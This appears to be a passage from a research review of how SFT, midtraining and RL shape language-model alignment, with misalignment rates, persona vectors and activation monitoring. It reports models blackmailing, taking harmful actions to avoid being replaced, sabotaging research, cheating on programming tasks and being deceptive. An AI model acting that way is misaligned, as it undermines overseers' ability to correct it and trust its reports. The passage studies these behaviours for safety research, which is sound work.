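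The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 by SFT on situations much like the tests, using only responses in which the assistant behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. Responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice worked much better. The researchers then tried data in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows the average misalignment rate on the three kinds of test.

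| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the test-like situations didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Two models with equally good test results could therefore behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

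The quality of the responses accounts for most of the benefit on the tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that advice is a better subject for training. The last step in producing the advice data was to have Claude rewrite every response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. All these models learned by SFT, yet their misalignment rates ranged from 19% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards.

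They also trained models on documents such as invented blog posts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they did not target blackmail.

To find out whether such gains last, the researchers ran RL on four versions of a smaller Claude model in environments that reward harmlessness. Before RL, one version had received only generic SFT. The other three had trained on constitution documents and then received generic SFT, SFT on harmless behaviour, or SFT on questions about the model's values. The advantage of the constitution documents and the better SFT data persisted through RL, and the researchers report that these methods and RL reinforced each other. This is weaker evidence about RL that rewards something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods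 to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

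### The same fine-tuning can teach different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that identical fine-tuning can have different results depending on the midtraining that comes before it. In this extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of invented documents about how the model should behave. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to valuing affordability, while the other attributed the same preferences to pro-American values.

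Both copies then went through identical SFT on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The results held across four seeds.

So the fine-tuning method and the fine-tuning data together aren't enough to predict what a model will learn. In the terms of D'Amour and colleagues, the cheese conversations leave several solutions in *F\**, and the earlier documents determine which one the model reaches.

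Midtraining also reduced misalignment in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues tested models as company email agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Midtraining followed by SFT on simple conversations lowered the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. SFT alone, on responses with written-out reasoning, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With much more data, however, SFT with reasoning caught up with midtraining on Qwen3-32B.

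*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training can undo the effect. Its models assign ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then had SFT on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

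When the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive lowered these rates to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the charter model trained with the replacements still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained without them, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

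They also compared SFT and RL after the same midtraining, using Gemma-4-26B-A4B. With SFT on the ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model. With RL on the ambiguous task and no written-out reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the charter model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the profitable crew anyway.

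A possible reason is that RL rewards whichever motive already produces most of the model's answers. If a model tends to look for the cheapest crew, and this gives the right answer on every training example, the rewards don't push it toward a different motive. The experiment is rare evidence that the choice between SFT and RL affects which of two motives a model acts on, but most conditions had only one seed. The control model had also trained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million for the charter model.

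Midtraining was less reliable for rules that never appeared in fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time if midtraining had covered them and 19% if it hadn't. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described those two rules without showing examples of them. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models follow the others less.

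OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a mostly negative result from March 2026. The researchers trained models similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, on an equal amount about systems that behave badly, or on neither. They then trained all three models to reason, using SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, without safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. On realistic tasks that required them to act, their average scores did not differ significantly. In some conversation tests, the model trained on documents about bad behavior did better than the one trained on documents about good behavior.

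Anthropic's documents may have worked better because they described Claude's own character and its RL rewarded harmlessness. The amount of text can't easily explain the difference, since Anthropic's collection was about the same size. Li and colleagues likewise got their large improvements only when they combined midtraining with SFT on matching behaviour. Midtraining seems most useful when later training supports the same values, so a forecast based on the documents alone can easily be wrong.

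### Forecasts before and during training

Persona vectors are an attempt to predict changes in a model's character from its activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between its activations in the two cases as the trait's vector. They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that the vectors predicted and controlled the changes in character that narrow fine-tuning produced.

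There are two ways to use such a vector. The simpler one measures how far a model has moved along it during fine-tuning. This can give a warning, but only once training is under way. The other looks at the training data beforehand. Lambert describes a projection difference, which compares a training response with what the model would have written itself. For a prompt *x*, a training response *y*, the model's own response *y*′ and a persona vector *v*, it is

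(*h*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*x*, *y*′)) · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the model's activation vector for the response. Suppose a flattering training response scores 3 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own response scores 0.5, the difference is 2.5, and the example is likely to make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own response also scores 3, the difference is zero because the example teaches no additional flattery.

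The baseline for this method is a language model that reads the training data and flags suspicious examples. Lambert reports that the projection difference catches some examples that such filters miss. The method is therefore a useful addition to a filter, but it covers only traits that someone thought to look for.

The method also suits SFT better than RL. In RL, the model generates the first training responses itself, so the average difference between them and its usual responses is zero, whatever the reward favours. Forecasting the effects of RL would require comparing high-reward responses with low-reward ones, and repeating the comparison as the model changes.

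Persona vectors may also represent somewhat different things at different stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the vectors change throughout pretraining, mostly early on, and that these changes correspond to different versions of a trait. For example, sadism became a larger part of the "evil" persona early in its development.

The toxic persona feature can serve as a warning too. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad examples, when the tests still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

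This shows that the feature is more sensitive than a test with 44 questions, but not that it predicts what a particular model will do later. The models trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned in the tests, and the ones that did were different models trained on more bad data. The researchers had also chosen the feature because it controlled a kind of misalignment they already knew about. However, they found that the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the 100 that increased most on the fine-tuning data alone, so someone who didn't know what to test for might still have noticed them. Noticing them would be harder with real training data, since Minder and colleagues found that the traces of narrow fine-tuning mostly disappear when ordinary text is mixed in.

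Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers to. They recorded the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning and used a linear model to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, far more than when the researchers shuffled the scores. But shuffled scores are an easy baseline to beat. A better baseline would predict harmlessness from the question's subject, because a question about weapons probably gives a misaligned model more opportunity to cause harm than one about recipes. The method also requires training on the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it can't predict before fine-tuning whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

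A model's written reasoning can provide another warning. Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini sometimes named a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning after RL that rewarded bad answers. Lindsey expects this kind of evidence to become less reliable, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey therefore wants to monitor models' activations directly, and says Anthropic needs interpretability research partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.
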